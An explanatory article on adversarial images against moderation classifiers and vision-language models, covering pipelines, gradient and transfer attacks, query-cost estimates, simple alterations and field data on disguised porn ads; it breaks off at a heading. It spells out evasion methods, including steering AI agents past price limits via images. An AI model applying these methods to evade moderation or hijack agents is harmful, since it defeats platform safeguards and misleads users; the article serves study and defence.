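# Adversarial images and the automated systems that check uploaded pictures

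## What is an adversarial image, and what happens to a picture after upload?

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has deliberately made or altered so that an automated system produces a wrong result. The system might be a classifier that screens uploads for nudity, a program that compares new pictures with a list of banned ones, or an AI assistant that answers questions about a photograph. Some adversarial images look like ordinary pictures because the alteration changes many pixels very slightly. Others have obvious noise or strange colours but still work. Computer scientists have studied the effect since the early 2010s, mostly on research models that sort photographs into everyday categories.

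The effect matters outside the laboratory because software now makes most decisions about what people may post. People share billions of items a day on Meta's platforms Facebook and Instagram, according to the company's *How technology detects violations*. Meta automatically removes most of the material that breaks its rules, often before anybody has seen it. The company expects people to keep trying to get around its software. Whether altering a picture helps them depends on what happens to the file after upload.

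### From upload to appeal

An uploaded picture goes through an image-checking pipeline, a series of steps that starts with decoding the file and ends with a decision the uploader can sometimes contest. The large platforms publish only parts of their pipelines. Meta has to disclose some of its methods under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, and Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba write manuals for customers who rent their moderation software.

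Software first decodes the compressed JPEG or PNG file into a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. Services limit which images they accept. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, specifies in *detect-moderation-labels* that its moderation service takes JPEG and PNG files. Microsoft's service for analysing pictures together with text accepts images from 50 × 50 to 7,200 × 7,200 pixels. In *Image Moderation 2.0*, Alibaba Cloud recommends at least 200 × 200 pixels and warns that a lower resolution may make the results less accurate.

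Most image classifiers need an input of fixed size (224 × 224 pixels is common in research), so software usually shrinks or crops the picture next. Platforms also recompress pictures to save storage and bandwidth. Both operations change the pixel values an attacker has carefully chosen, which can make the attack fail. In its public account of its tools, Meta doesn't state what resolution its classifiers use or whether they run on the original file or a recompressed copy.

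Matching is the simplest check. Meta's software compares uploads with images, videos, text and links it has already identified as violating, and typically removes identical or nearly identical copies, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). A byte-for-byte comparison would fail if somebody resized the picture, so matching systems commonly compare perceptual hashes, which are short fingerprints meant to stay almost the same under resizing and recompression. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives an example with three pictures: a false headline about public health, a screenshot of that headline with a computer's menu bar along the top, and a near-copy in which two changed words make the headline true. The software should catch the first two and leave the third alone. Matching too loosely removes millions of legitimate posts, but if Meta matches too strictly,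 the software treats the screenshot as a new picture.

If a picture matches nothing on the list, a classifier can still flag it. A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples, so it can flag violations that nobody has seen before. It only predicts whether a picture breaks the rules. At Meta, a separate enforcement system uses that prediction to decide whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to a human reviewer.

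The rented services show more clearly what such predictions look like. Amazon's returns labels such as "Graphic Violence", each with a confidence score, and leaves out labels that score below 50% unless the customer asks for them, according to AWS's *ModerationLabel*. Google's rates the likelihood of each of five categories from "very unlikely" to "very likely", while OpenAI's returns a yes-or-no flag along with scores, according to *Old Tricks, New Models* by Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026). Microsoft's grades content by severity, according to its *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*. The customer then has to choose a cut-off. AWS advises that a higher minimum confidence makes it more likely that everything flagged is truly inappropriate, but lets some inappropriate content through untagged.

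The big platforms keep their thresholds secret, and Meta's report on Facebook contains none. The models are mostly secret too. OpenAI has said that its moderation service builds on GPT-4o, one of its general-purpose models, but Alecci and colleagues found that Amazon and Google disclose too little to characterise theirs.

Many pictures contain writing, and a meme may be harmless without its caption. Microsoft's service therefore offers optical character recognition, which extracts the text from a picture and analyses it together with the image. Without a step like this, a picture of a sentence can pass a check that would flag the same sentence as text. OpenAI's documentation, as Alecci and colleagues summarise it, lists hate and harassment as categories for text input only, so a hateful meme may go unflagged because those categories don't cover images, even if nobody tried to trick the system.

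Human reviewers see a small part of what the software processes. Meta says it orders their work by the severity of the possible harm, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. Each reviewer works through a queue and can pass hard cases to specialists, according to Meta's *How review teams work*, and the reviewers' decisions become training data for the next version of the classifiers. Amazon's customers can choose what triggers human review. AWS's *Reviewing inappropriate content with Amazon Augmented AI* describes two triggers, a random sample or any label whose confidence falls within a set range. With the second trigger, an alteration that lowers a picture's score from "certain" to "doubtful" may send it to a person, who will recognise it at once. To get past both the software and the reviewer, the alteration has to lower the score below the range.

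The share of enforcement that is automated varies widely by subject. Between January and June 2025, Meta removed 23.8 million pieces of content from Facebook in the EU, excluding advertisements and Marketplace listings, and automation accounted for 19.3 million of them. The automated share was 94% for adult nudity and sexual activity and 11% for violence and incitement (both calculated from the counts in Meta's report, which combines pictures with text and video). A trick that works on a nudity classifier therefore targets the main means of removal, while an incitement classifier is closer to an aid for human reviewers. Meta can also demote content rather than remove it. In those six months, it demoted about 285,000 items of violent and graphic content and removed about 26,000.

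An uploader who disagrees with the platform's decision can appeal. Facebook received 2.25 million complaints about removals in the EU over the same half-year and restored 786,034 items, though some of those restorations answered earlier complaints. In the nudity category, it restored 218,366 items, more than half the number of complaints (396,344). Across Facebook and Instagram, Meta later reversed 4.1% of its automated actions. That rate covers a wider range of actions than Meta's breakdown by language for ordinary Facebook posts, where the rate runs from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. Meta treats the rate as only a rough indicator, since some restored posts did break the rules and some wrongly removed posts are never restored.

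People in the EU can also take disputes to independent bodies outside the platform. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, and accepts disputes about content left up as well as content taken down (*Transparency Report*, 2026). It received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 (Euronews, 2026).

Appeals reveal wrongful removals far better than they reveal evasion. Before Meta switches on a new classifier, it logs what the classifier would have done and has human reviewers check those decisions against current posts. After launch, the company tracks the number of actions, the number of appeals and the share of appeals that succeed. A picture that evades the classifier produces no action, so its uploader has nothing to appeal. Someone else has to report it, or it has to turn up in a random sample that Meta audits.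 Reports do catch some missed content. In those six months, people whose reports Meta had rejected asked it to review 1.94 million pieces of ordinary Facebook content again, and Meta then removed about 190,000 of them.

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a phased move to more advanced AI systems, which the company will mainly rely on once they have consistently outperformed its existing methods in tests. People will still write the policies and make the most consequential decisions, including the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

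### A definition with a budget

The research literature defines an adversarial image more narrowly than the opening sentence above might suggest. Write *x* for a picture, treated as a list of *n* pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, and *f(x)* for the system's output, which is correct to begin with. Then *x* + δ is an adversarial image if

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i from 1 to n.

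The list of changes δ is called the perturbation, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed to any single value. Researchers usually write ε as a fraction of 255, because most picture files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to eight steps, about 3% of the full range. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used budgets of 16/255 or less in their main experiments, because people see changes of that size as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

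*Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) uses the example of a road sign to explain why attacks are given a budget. If somebody paints a yield symbol onto a stop sign, the sign shows something different, and a model that now outputs "yield" is right. An attack is interesting only if the picture still shows what it showed before. That condition depends on human eyesight, and nobody can write it down exactly, so the budget is used as a crude substitute that a computer can check.

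Limits on how far each pixel may change are too strict for uploads, because the followers of an account that posts banned pictures want to see them and will put up with grain, a strange tint or a blurred patch. Alecci and colleagues tested alterations of this kind, including inverted colours and scattered black and white dots, on three commercial moderation services. Inverting colours can change a pixel value by all 255 steps, far more than any budget in the literature allows, and people can still tell what the picture shows. All three services passed altered versions of some pictures they had flagged. The researchers counted only pictures that the service had originally flagged, so that its ordinary misses would not inflate the attack success rate, which is the share of those pictures that passed after alteration.

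The wider definition therefore still requires that someone deliberately altered the picture and that the system misjudges it. It also requires that the intended viewers can still make out what they came to see, which replaces the limit on pixel changes.

### Why many tiny changes add up

It is not obvious that moving pixel values by 3% should matter to a classifier at all. A very simple classifier shows how it can. Suppose that it multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results, together with a constant *b*, to get a score:

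s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), converts the score s into a probability that the picture is forbidden. A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 3 gives about 0.95.

A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Let the weights have a mean absolute size of 0.001, some positive and some negative, and let the picture start with a score of 3. Changing value *i* by δᵢ shifts the score by wᵢδᵢ. An attacker who wants the score as low as possible therefore lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one, each by the full ε. Every change now pushes the score down, and with ε = 8/255 the total shift is

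(8/255) × 150,528 × 0.001 ≈ 4.7.

The score drops from 3 to about −1.7 and the probability from about 0.95 to about 0.15. (In practice the shift would be a little smaller, since a value already at 0 or 255 has no room to move in one direction.)

The average change contributes only about 0.00003 to the score, but the sum is large because there are 150,528 changes and they all move the score in the same direction. Random noise of the same size has little effect because its changes mostly cancel out. If all the weights have the same magnitude and the direction of each change is random, the score typically moves by about 0.012, nearly 400 times less. This is why a classifier can correctly label grainy phone photos and still mislabel an adversarial image that looks cleaner.

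Evasion also becomes easier when a platform raises its removal threshold to spare innocent users. The attacker in this example needs a budget of 6/255 if the platform removes every picture above a probability of 0.5, but only 2/255 if the threshold is 0.9.

Real image classifiers are not linear. They are neural networks, which pass the pixel values through many layers, and the effect of changing one pixel depends on the values of the others. Close to any given picture, however, a linear approximation often holds well enough for an attack. The gradient, which records how fast the model's error grows as each pixel value changes, takes over the role of the weights, and the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction that increases the error:

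x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y)),

where *J* measures the error and *y* is the correct answer. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that this method, the fast gradient sign method, rests on the observation that many models, neural networks included, behave in a very linear way with respect to their input.

The approximation gets worse with distance from the original picture, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, a standard image classifier of the time, with a budget of 16/255 on random samples of 102 pictures. The classifier still labeled 36.3% of the pictures correctly after the one-step attack, but only 1.0% of a different sample after the strongest of their step-by-step attacks.

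Battista Biggio and colleagues published similar attacks on simpler classifiers in 2013. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, Christian Szegedy and colleagues were the first to fool an image-recognition network with changes that people could not see, in a paper that appeared between 2013 and 2014. In all early work on attacking neural networks, researchers assumed that the attacker could give the model exact pixel values. Kurakin and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2016. They printed clean and altered pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the photos to the classifier. It correctly classified 79.8% of the clean pictures and 36.4% of those altered by the one-step method at 16/255.

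Their experiment is relevant to uploads because resizing and recompression also change the attacker's pixel values before the picture reaches the model. The most effective attack on digital files, a step-by-step method, was also the most fragile. The classifier's accuracy on its pictures rose from 1.0% to 60.0% once they were printed and photographed. In separate tests, JPEG compression, blur and added noise undid as many as 80–90% of the step-by-step attacks, though never all of them. The attacker in these tests did not prepare for such processing, so one who did might succeed more often.

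### What attackers want, know and must preserve

An attacker on an image-checking pipeline has one of three goals. Evasion means getting a picture that breaks the rules classed as acceptable. An induced false alarm means getting a harmless picture classed as forbidden, so that its owner could lose a post or an account. Steering means getting a particular answer, such as a chosen reply from an AI assistant asked to describe the picture. Goodfellow and colleagues use the more general terms "untargeted" for an attack that accepts any wrong answer and "targeted" for one that needs a specific wrong answer. They also list an easier goal, reducing the model's confidence, which is often enough for evasion. A banned picture can pass a nudity check if its nudity score falls below the threshold, whether the classifier labels it "beach" or "sofa".

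Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, they have its architecture and parameters, so they can compute the gradient directly and test the attack privately before using it. In a black-box attack, they see only the model's outputs. Nearly everyone who uploads a picture to a large platform is limited to black-box attacks, and has to either develop the attack on a substitute model and hope it works on the real one, or learn from the system's responses. A paid moderation service returns scores to its customers, while a social network shows an uploader little more than whether the post stayed up. Uploaders also have less control over the input, because the platform's software turns their file into the pixel values that the model receives.

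How visible an alteration can be depends on who must still recognise the picture and who must not notice the change. Banned material that circulates among willing viewers only has to be recognisable to them, so the alterations can be ugly. A fraudulent advertisement has to look respectable to strangers, which rules out most ugly alterations. An attacker who wants to induce a false alarm may need the victim to post or save the picture, so the victim must not notice the alteration. In that case, the tight limits on how much an image may change in the research literature are realistic.

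A perturbation tuned to a classifier does not fool human reviewers, who see the same picture as the audience does. An evading picture therefore stays up only if no reviewer sees it. A reviewer may still see it after publication, when any viewer can report it and a post that spreads quickly moves up the reviewers' queue.

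## How can someone fool a system whose workings are hidden?

People who upload pictures to a large platform can't compute the gradient of its hidden model. They have to prepare the attack on another model, estimate the gradient from the system's answers, or do without a gradient and blur the picture or cover part of it.

### Preparing the attack on another model

Anyone can download a public image model and attack it in private as a stand-in for the hidden system. Researchers call the stand-in a surrogate model. A perturbation made against one model tends to fool another, which they call transfer.

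Transfer attacks often work on embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers by which a model represents what a picture shows, and the part of the model that produces it from the pixels is the encoder. Two photos of dogs get similar embeddings, while a dog and a bedside lamp get quite different ones. The attacker chooses a target picture *z* and alters the original *x* until several surrogates represent it much as they represent *z*. If the surrogates have encoders E₁ to E_K, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

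S(x + δ) = sim(E₁(x + δ), E₁(z)) + … + sim(E_K(x + δ), E_K(z)), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

Here "sim" measures how similar two embeddings are. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated.

The usual way to find δ is projected gradient descent, a version of the step-by-step attacks on known models. Each step is

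xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇S(xₜ))).

The attacker moves every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that raises S and then applies the projection Π, which pulls any value that has strayed too far back to the edge of the budget. With a budget of 8/255, a pixel that started at 100 has to stay between 92 and 108, so a step that would take it to 110 leaves it at 108. (The word "descent" comes from the equivalent version that lowers an error instead of raising a similarity.)

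*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) uses a typical set-up. Its surrogates are three versions of CLIP, a public model trained on pictures and their captions. The study pairs 1,000 source pictures with 1,000 target pictures and tests the resulting pictures on 15 vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text.

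### Why a borrowed perturbation can work

The simple linear classifier from the previous section shows what transfer depends on. Its attacker shifted the score by 4.7 because every change had the right sign for the weight it met. Suppose that the attacker has only a surrogate, whose weights have the same sign as the hidden model's for a share *p* of the pixel values. If all weights are the same size, some changes now push the hidden model's score the wrong way, and the total shift is

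4.7 × (2p − 1).

With p = 0.8, the shift is 2.8, so a picture that started with a score of 3 stays just above 0 and the platform still removes it. Doubling the budget to 16/255 doubles the shift, and the picture passes. With p = 0.5, the surrogate is no better than chance, so a larger budget doesn't help.

It is not settled why an image altered to fool one model can also fool others that were trained separately. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes the reasons as unknown but points to a 2019 study led by Andrew Ilyas, which located the weakness in the training data rather than in any one model. On that account, photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help to tell the categories apart. Models trained on similar photographs learn to rely on the same patterns, whatever their architecture,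 so a perturbation that disturbs those patterns misleads all of them.

Vision-language models can share components as well as data, because developers often build them around a ready-made encoder. Two public models, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, use the same version of CLIP, according to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), whereas Qwen2.5-VL and Kimi-VL use their own encoders. If a hidden system contains a public encoder, the attacker already has the most important part of that system.

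In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked four public vision-language models using only their encoders, which hold between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters. On one model, this produced an adversarial image in about 100 seconds, while attacking the whole model had produced none after more than 20 minutes. With a budget of about 13/255, at least 93% of the altered pictures received a description that a separate language model judged to differ in meaning from the original one. Getting a model to describe a specific other picture was much harder and worked in about 2% to 47% of cases, depending on the model and the budget, although the researchers had made the task difficult by pairing pictures at random.

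Zini and colleagues argue that an attacker could use such pictures against any system with the same encoder. However, they only attacked models whose encoders they had full access to, and they left transfer between architectures to future work.

*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of pictures that lead AI agents to ignore price limits, suggests that attackers lose much of their advantage when the encoder changes. In a preliminary test, its attack succeeded in 82% of cases on CLIP, 52% on a close relative of CLIP, and 45% and 39% on two other encoders. The study also shows why attackers use more than one surrogate. Perturbations made on either of two surrogates alone fooled OpenAI's GPT-4o in 13% or 16% of cases, while those made on both together fooled it in 41%. Adding a third and a fourth surrogate raised the rate only to 45%.

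### When transfer fails

An attacker has to guess what the hidden model looks like. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the guess is wrong. DUMB stands for dataset source, model architecture and balance (the ratio between the classes in the training data). They trained 72 classifiers on three simple tasks: telling bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs and men from women. Each classifier had one of three architectures and was trained on pictures from either Bing or Google, with the two classes in one of four ratios. The researchers then prepared seven kinds of optimised attack on every classifier and tried them on all the classifiers for the same task. They also tried six simple alterations such as blur, for a total of 12,960 tests.

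Architecture made the largest difference. Attacks did better when the surrogate and the hidden model shared an architecture, even if their training pictures came from different search engines, and mostly failed when the architectures differed. A tight limit on the size of the perturbations doesn't explain these failures, since the study considered values of ε up to 0.3, or about 76/255. The most successful attack was designed to transfer between models and looks for perturbations that still work when the picture shifts slightly. In telling men from women, it succeeded almost every time in four of the eight combinations of matching and mismatched conditions, but it too did much worse when the architectures differed.

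The classifiers also made the most mistakes with ordinary pictures on that task. Attacks transferred worst on bikes and motorbikes, where the classifiers were nearly perfect. Alecci and colleagues infer that models with mediocre accuracy are easier to attack. If so, moderation classifiers may be vulnerable, because many of the pictures they check are borderline. When a hidden model had been trained on four times as many pictures of one class as of the other, an attacker could easily pass off the rare class as the common one but could hardly do the reverse. A moderation classifier trained on few forbidden pictures and many harmless ones might therefore be easier to evade than to trick into a false alarm. However, the study's three architectures are old and small, and its two-way tasks are much simpler than applying a platform's rules.

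In *DUMB and DUMBer*, Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025) extended the test to hidden models defended by adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial images to the training data. They compared nine versions of this defence with ordinary training, using 240 hidden models per task and about 130,000 evaluations. In 20.53% of the evaluations, the defended model was easier to fool than the undefended one. The surrogate and hidden model had different architectures in two thirds of all pairings but in 81% of these failures (calculated from the study's design and its breakdown of failures).

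In 73% of the failures, the attack had fooled the undefended model less than a fifth of the time, so the finding is less alarming than it sounds. The study measures relative change, so it counts a rise in the attack success rate from 4% to 6% as 50% worse. Strong attacks rarely did better against a defended model. *DUMB and DUMBer* therefore mostly shows that the defence has erratic effects on attacks that rarely transfer. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) has since applied a shortened version of the scheme to software that detects faked faces.

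These experiments suggest that transfer to a commercial model with a secret architecture should usually fail, and early results agree. In 2017, Liu and colleagues prepared targeted attacks on several surrogates and tried them on Clarifai's image-recognition service. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) reports that only 18% transferred.

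Success rates have since risen a great deal. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% on five current commercial vision-language models, 21.5 percentage points more than the best earlier method. This may be because these attacks target embeddings rather than the border between two categories. Companies also train their encoders on vast collections of web pictures, which probably overlap more than the training data of two small classifiers.

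Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because each paper defines success differently. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) reports that about 67% of its attacks succeeded on two commercial models that captioned the altered pictures. It counts an attack as successful if the caption matches the picture less well than captions of unaltered pictures do on average. About half of the captions of unaltered pictures would fall below that average too. An older method scored 53% on one of the two models, which may be barely better than no attack. The new method still beats the older one when the paper averages results over a range of thresholds, but that doesn't show how many captions were wrong.

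### Learning from the system's answers

An attacker who can submit as many pictures as they like doesn't need a surrogate. Suppose that the system returns a score. The attacker adds a faint random pattern to the picture and notes the score, then subtracts the same pattern from the original and notes the score again. If the two scores differ, the pattern lies partly along the gradient, and the size of the difference indicates how much. Averaging over *n* random patterns u₁ to uₙ, each weighted by its difference, gives an estimate of the gradient:

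g ≈ (1 / 2nσ) × the sum over i of [s(x + σuᵢ) − s(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ,

where *s* is the score and σ the strength of the patterns. The attacker takes a step of projected gradient descent with this estimate and repeats the procedure from the new picture.

Ilyas and colleagues used this method in 2018 against a standard research classifier that they treated as hidden. Testing each pixel value separately would have taken 536,406 queries for one gradient. With random patterns, a whole attack took a median of 11,550 queries. The attacks succeeded in 99.2% of cases, even though they had to make the classifier put each picture in a randomly chosen category. Each pixel value could change by at most 0.05 of its full range, or about 13/255.

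Many systems reveal less than a full list of scores. The median number of queries rose to 49,624 when the classifier gave only its top label and that label's score. When it gave only the label, the median was 2.7 million queries and 90% of attacks succeeded.

An attacker who sees only labels needs so many queries because labels don't change gradually. A small alteration usually leaves the label as it was, so the attacker can't tell whether it helped. Ilyas and colleagues therefore started from a picture that already had the label they wanted and moved it step by step towards the picture they wanted people to see. Along the way, they added random noise many times and counted how often the label stayed the same. If it usually does, the picture is probably far from the point where its label would change, so the count can replace a score.

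At the time, Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500. At that price, 11,550 queries would have cost about $22 and 2.7 million about $6,500.

The researchers also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels pictures. They turned a photo of a dog into what looked like a photo of skiers, which the service still labelled "dog" with 91% confidence. The budget was 0.1, twice that of the other tests. They gave no query count, but *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) puts it at roughly 20,000 for this picture. The test showed that a service could be open to a targeted attack even when the company kept its model, its list of labels and most of its scores secret. It dates from the winter of 2017–18, so it is weak evidence about Google's present service.

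Surrogates can greatly reduce the number of queries. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) used 20 surrogates to change Google Cloud Vision's top label for 91 of 100 pictures, with an average of 2.9 queries per picture and a budget of 12/255. This goal was easier than getting skiers labelled as a dog, because any new top label counted, even one close in meaning to the old one. Surrogates also help when the system returns only a decision. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) found that using five ordinary classifiers as surrogates made an attack on CLIP more effective, even though CLIP had been trained in an entirely different way.

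### The price of a flagged query

All these counts treat one query as being as good as another. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, object that this is wrong for systems that look for forbidden material. A platform accepts thousands of holiday photos from one account without concern, but a picture that its classifier flags can lead to a warning, a restriction or a ban. They propose a different measure:

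cost = (all queries × c₀) + (flagged queries × c_flagged),

where c₀ is the small cost of any query and c_flagged the much larger extra cost of one that the classifier flags. From the limits that Facebook and Twitter published in 2023, they estimate that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an accepted one.

Older attacks do badly on this measure because they locate the border between "accepted" and "flagged" by repeatedly crossing it. In tests, a research classifier flagged between 50% and 84% of their queries. An attack called RayS needed a median of only 328 queries to get within a distortion limit of 8/255, but the classifier flagged 244 of them.

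The researchers reduced that share with an idea from a well-known puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. Testing the middle floor first and then repeatedly halving the range takes the fewest drops but breaks many eggs, while starting at the bottom and going up one floor at a time breaks only one. Similarly, an attacker can approach the border from the accepted side in small steps and stop at the first flagged picture. This takes more queries in total, but most of them are not flagged. The redesigned attacks made 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, but some needed at least 350 times as many queries in total, which Debenedetti and colleagues consider likely impractical.

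The researchers then tested RayS and their own version of it on a commercial nudity detector, using 200 pictures from a standard research collection that another classifier had marked as unsafe. The detector was much harder to evade than the research models. They suspect this is because pixel values are whole numbers, so an attacker can't change a value by less than 1/255 and can't measure very small improvements. RayS needed 172 flagged queries per picture and their version needed 79. The typical perturbation was still 32/255, which people can see.

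The service did nothing about flagged queries, since its customers are supposed to send it such pictures. A social network would be stricter; Meta's rules at the time imposed a one-day restriction after seven violations. Debenedetti and colleagues calculate that an attacker who abandons each account at that point would need about 12 accounts with their method and about 25 with RayS.

That figure covers a single picture and assumes that the platform tells the uploader clearly and quickly what its classifier decided. A platform that shows a doubtful post to fewer people, or sends it to a reviewer, gives the attacker a late or ambiguous answer. The calculation also leaves out systems that look for series of similar uploads. An attacker could instead use the platform's answers to train a surrogate, but would have to submit many forbidden pictures, and the platform would flag those too.

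### Alterations that need no model

The simplest alterations are not tailored to the model. Alecci and colleagues included six in their 2023 study: blur, random noise, conversion to grey, inverted colours, scattered black and white dots, and a black square placed over part of the picture. These can still work, because the altered picture may look unlike anything in the classifier's training data, or because the square hides whatever the classifier relied on.

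These alterations were mostly weak against the study's classifiers. The black square worked best but also damaged the picture most. For each task, the researchers made 336 comparisons, testing every simple alteration against every optimised attack under all eight combinations of conditions. The simple alteration won 79 of them for bikes and motorbikes, 81 for cats and dogs, and 101 for men and women. The researchers call simple alterations "solid offensive black-box techniques", which overstates the results, since these methods lost about 70% or more of the comparisons in each task.

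Crude alterations such as blur beat optimised attacks mainly where the surrogate and the hidden model had different architectures. An optimised perturbation loses most of its effect in that case, whereas blur doesn't depend on knowing the model. Marchiori and colleagues found the same pattern in their larger study, where blur and the black square sometimes beat optimised attacks on average. In the tests mentioned in the previous section, inverted colours and scattered dots also got some pictures past commercial moderation services.

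### What each route costs

| | Transfer | Querying | Simple alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Public models that resemble the hidden one | Many answers from the hidden system, ideally scores | None |
| Cost per picture | Minutes of computing | From a few queries with good surrogates to millions with bare labels | Almost nothing |
| Visibility | Slight with a small budget | Slight on research models, noticeable on a commercial detector | Usually obvious |
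| Risk of detection | None until the picture goes up | High, because many queries contain flagged pictures | None until the picture goes up, but viewers and reviewers may notice |

Debenedetti and colleagues describe transfer attacks as perfectly stealthy because they make no flagged queries. In practice, the upload is itself a query, and the platform flags it if the transfer fails. Even so, the comparison favours transfer for anyone with many pictures to post. If only 18% of attempts succeed, as in the early attack on Clarifai, the attacker collects between four and five flagged uploads for every picture that passes, against 79 for the most economical query attack on the commercial detector. At 67%, it would be one flagged upload for every two pictures that pass. (These rates come from tests on general image models, so a moderation classifier could be harder or easier to fool.)

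If an attacker needs one particular picture to pass, a failed transfer attack tells them only that the perturbation didn't work, and they have to guess again with other surrogate models or a larger perturbation. They can learn how to improve the picture by querying the system, but on a social network they may lose a dozen accounts before it gets through.

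## What do people who evade image filters actually do?

The most detailed field evidence concerns advertisers who posted pornographic pictures on two Chinese platforms in 2018. They used simple alterations such as noise, blur and covered patches, the kind that did poorly in the previous section's laboratory comparisons. They made up for failures by posting many versions from many accounts. Researchers who searched the advertisers' pictures for subtle, computed perturbations found none.

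### Advertisements on Tieba and Weibo

*Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019) examined pictures that combine sexual content with an advertiser's contact details. Most promote pornographic videos, apps or websites, and a few promote gambling sites or drugs. The researchers collected them from Baidu Tieba, a large group of forums run by the search company Baidu, and Sina Weibo, a microblogging site. Both platforms and Chinese law prohibited explicit content.

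From mid-March to mid-July 2018, the researchers' software kept revisiting the latest posts in Tieba's 63 most active forums, to catch pictures before moderators deleted them. It gathered 3.81 million distinct pictures. In July and August, it gathered another 229,000 from comments on popular Weibo accounts.

The researchers had four million pictures, too many to look through by hand, and wanted the ones that existing detectors missed, so they built their own tool, Malèna. Advertisers have to leave their contact details and some of the sexual content visible to attract customers, and Malèna looked for both. It first discarded every picture without writing or a QR code, since these couldn't contain contact details. It then located the people in each remaining picture, cut them out and gave the cut-outs to a classifier trained on about 85,000 pornographic and 102,000 harmless pictures. Cutting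 out the people greatly reduced the effect of clutter elsewhere in the picture. Finally, Malèna ran everything it had flagged through four existing detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and kept the pictures that at least one of them had missed.

It found 4,353 pictures, or about one in 930. Of these, 78% came from Tieba, but they made up a larger share of the pictures on Weibo (0.42%, compared with 0.09% on Tieba).

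The number of these that were genuine is less certain than the study's accuracy test suggests. In that test, Malèna found 212 of 250 disguised advertisements and wrongly flagged 21 of 250 other pictures, including some of athletes and comic books. At that error rate, it would have flagged more than 300,000 harmless pictures in the full collection. It flagged only 4,353 pictures, so the test pictures can't have been typical. However, the researchers called more than 4,000 of the finds "confirmed" and sorted them by type of alteration, which suggests that people looked at them.

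| Alteration | Pictures | Share of the 4,353 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible noise | 2,130 | 49% |
| Covering part of the picture | 1,517 | 35% |
| Rotation | 1,083 | 25% |
| Blur | 829 | 19% |
| Changed colours | 160 | 4% |
| Overlaid texture | 132 | 3% |
| Transparency or blending with another picture | 46 | 1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because advertisers combined methods, and 816 pictures had at least three. For the counts to be consistent, at least 88 pictures must have had none of the seven alterations. Those may be ordinary detector mistakes rather than evasion.

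Yahoo's detector caught 39.7% of the pictures, Baidu's 35.5%, Google's 30.1% and Clarifai's 28.5%, while 35.6% got past all four. These figures make the detectors look worse than they were, because Malèna dropped every picture that all four caught and the researchers never saw pictures that the platforms had blocked at upload. An advertiser who disguised a picture in 2018 therefore had a lower chance of success than the 60–70% these figures imply.

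To measure the effect of the alterations, Yuan and colleagues took 250 undisguised pornographic pictures and applied five of the methods at four settings each. They ran all 5,250 pictures, including the originals, through Google's and Yahoo's detectors. All five methods made the detectors markedly worse at some settings. Google's detector was less sensitive than Yahoo's to blur and transparency, but more sensitive to noise. Yahoo's model was public, so the researchers could also inspect its first layer, and they saw that the alterations had degraded the outlines it extracts from a picture.

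They then looked for the subtle perturbations that most research focuses on. They searched the pictures that evaded all four detectors for ones with no visible alteration and found none, even when they included pictures without contact details. To check that Malèna could have found such pictures, they made 200 with a strong gradient-based attack on Yahoo's model. Yahoo's model let all 200 through, and Malèna caught 196.

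This check is weaker than it looks. The researchers had tuned the perturbations to Yahoo's model and to the whole picture, whereas Malèna applies a different classifier to cut-outs. Perturbations often fail on a model they weren't made for, and one designed to transfer might have fooled Malèna too. Still, Yahoo had released its model in 2017, so any advertiser with some technical skill could have computed perturbations against it, but there is no sign that any did.

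### Many versions, many accounts

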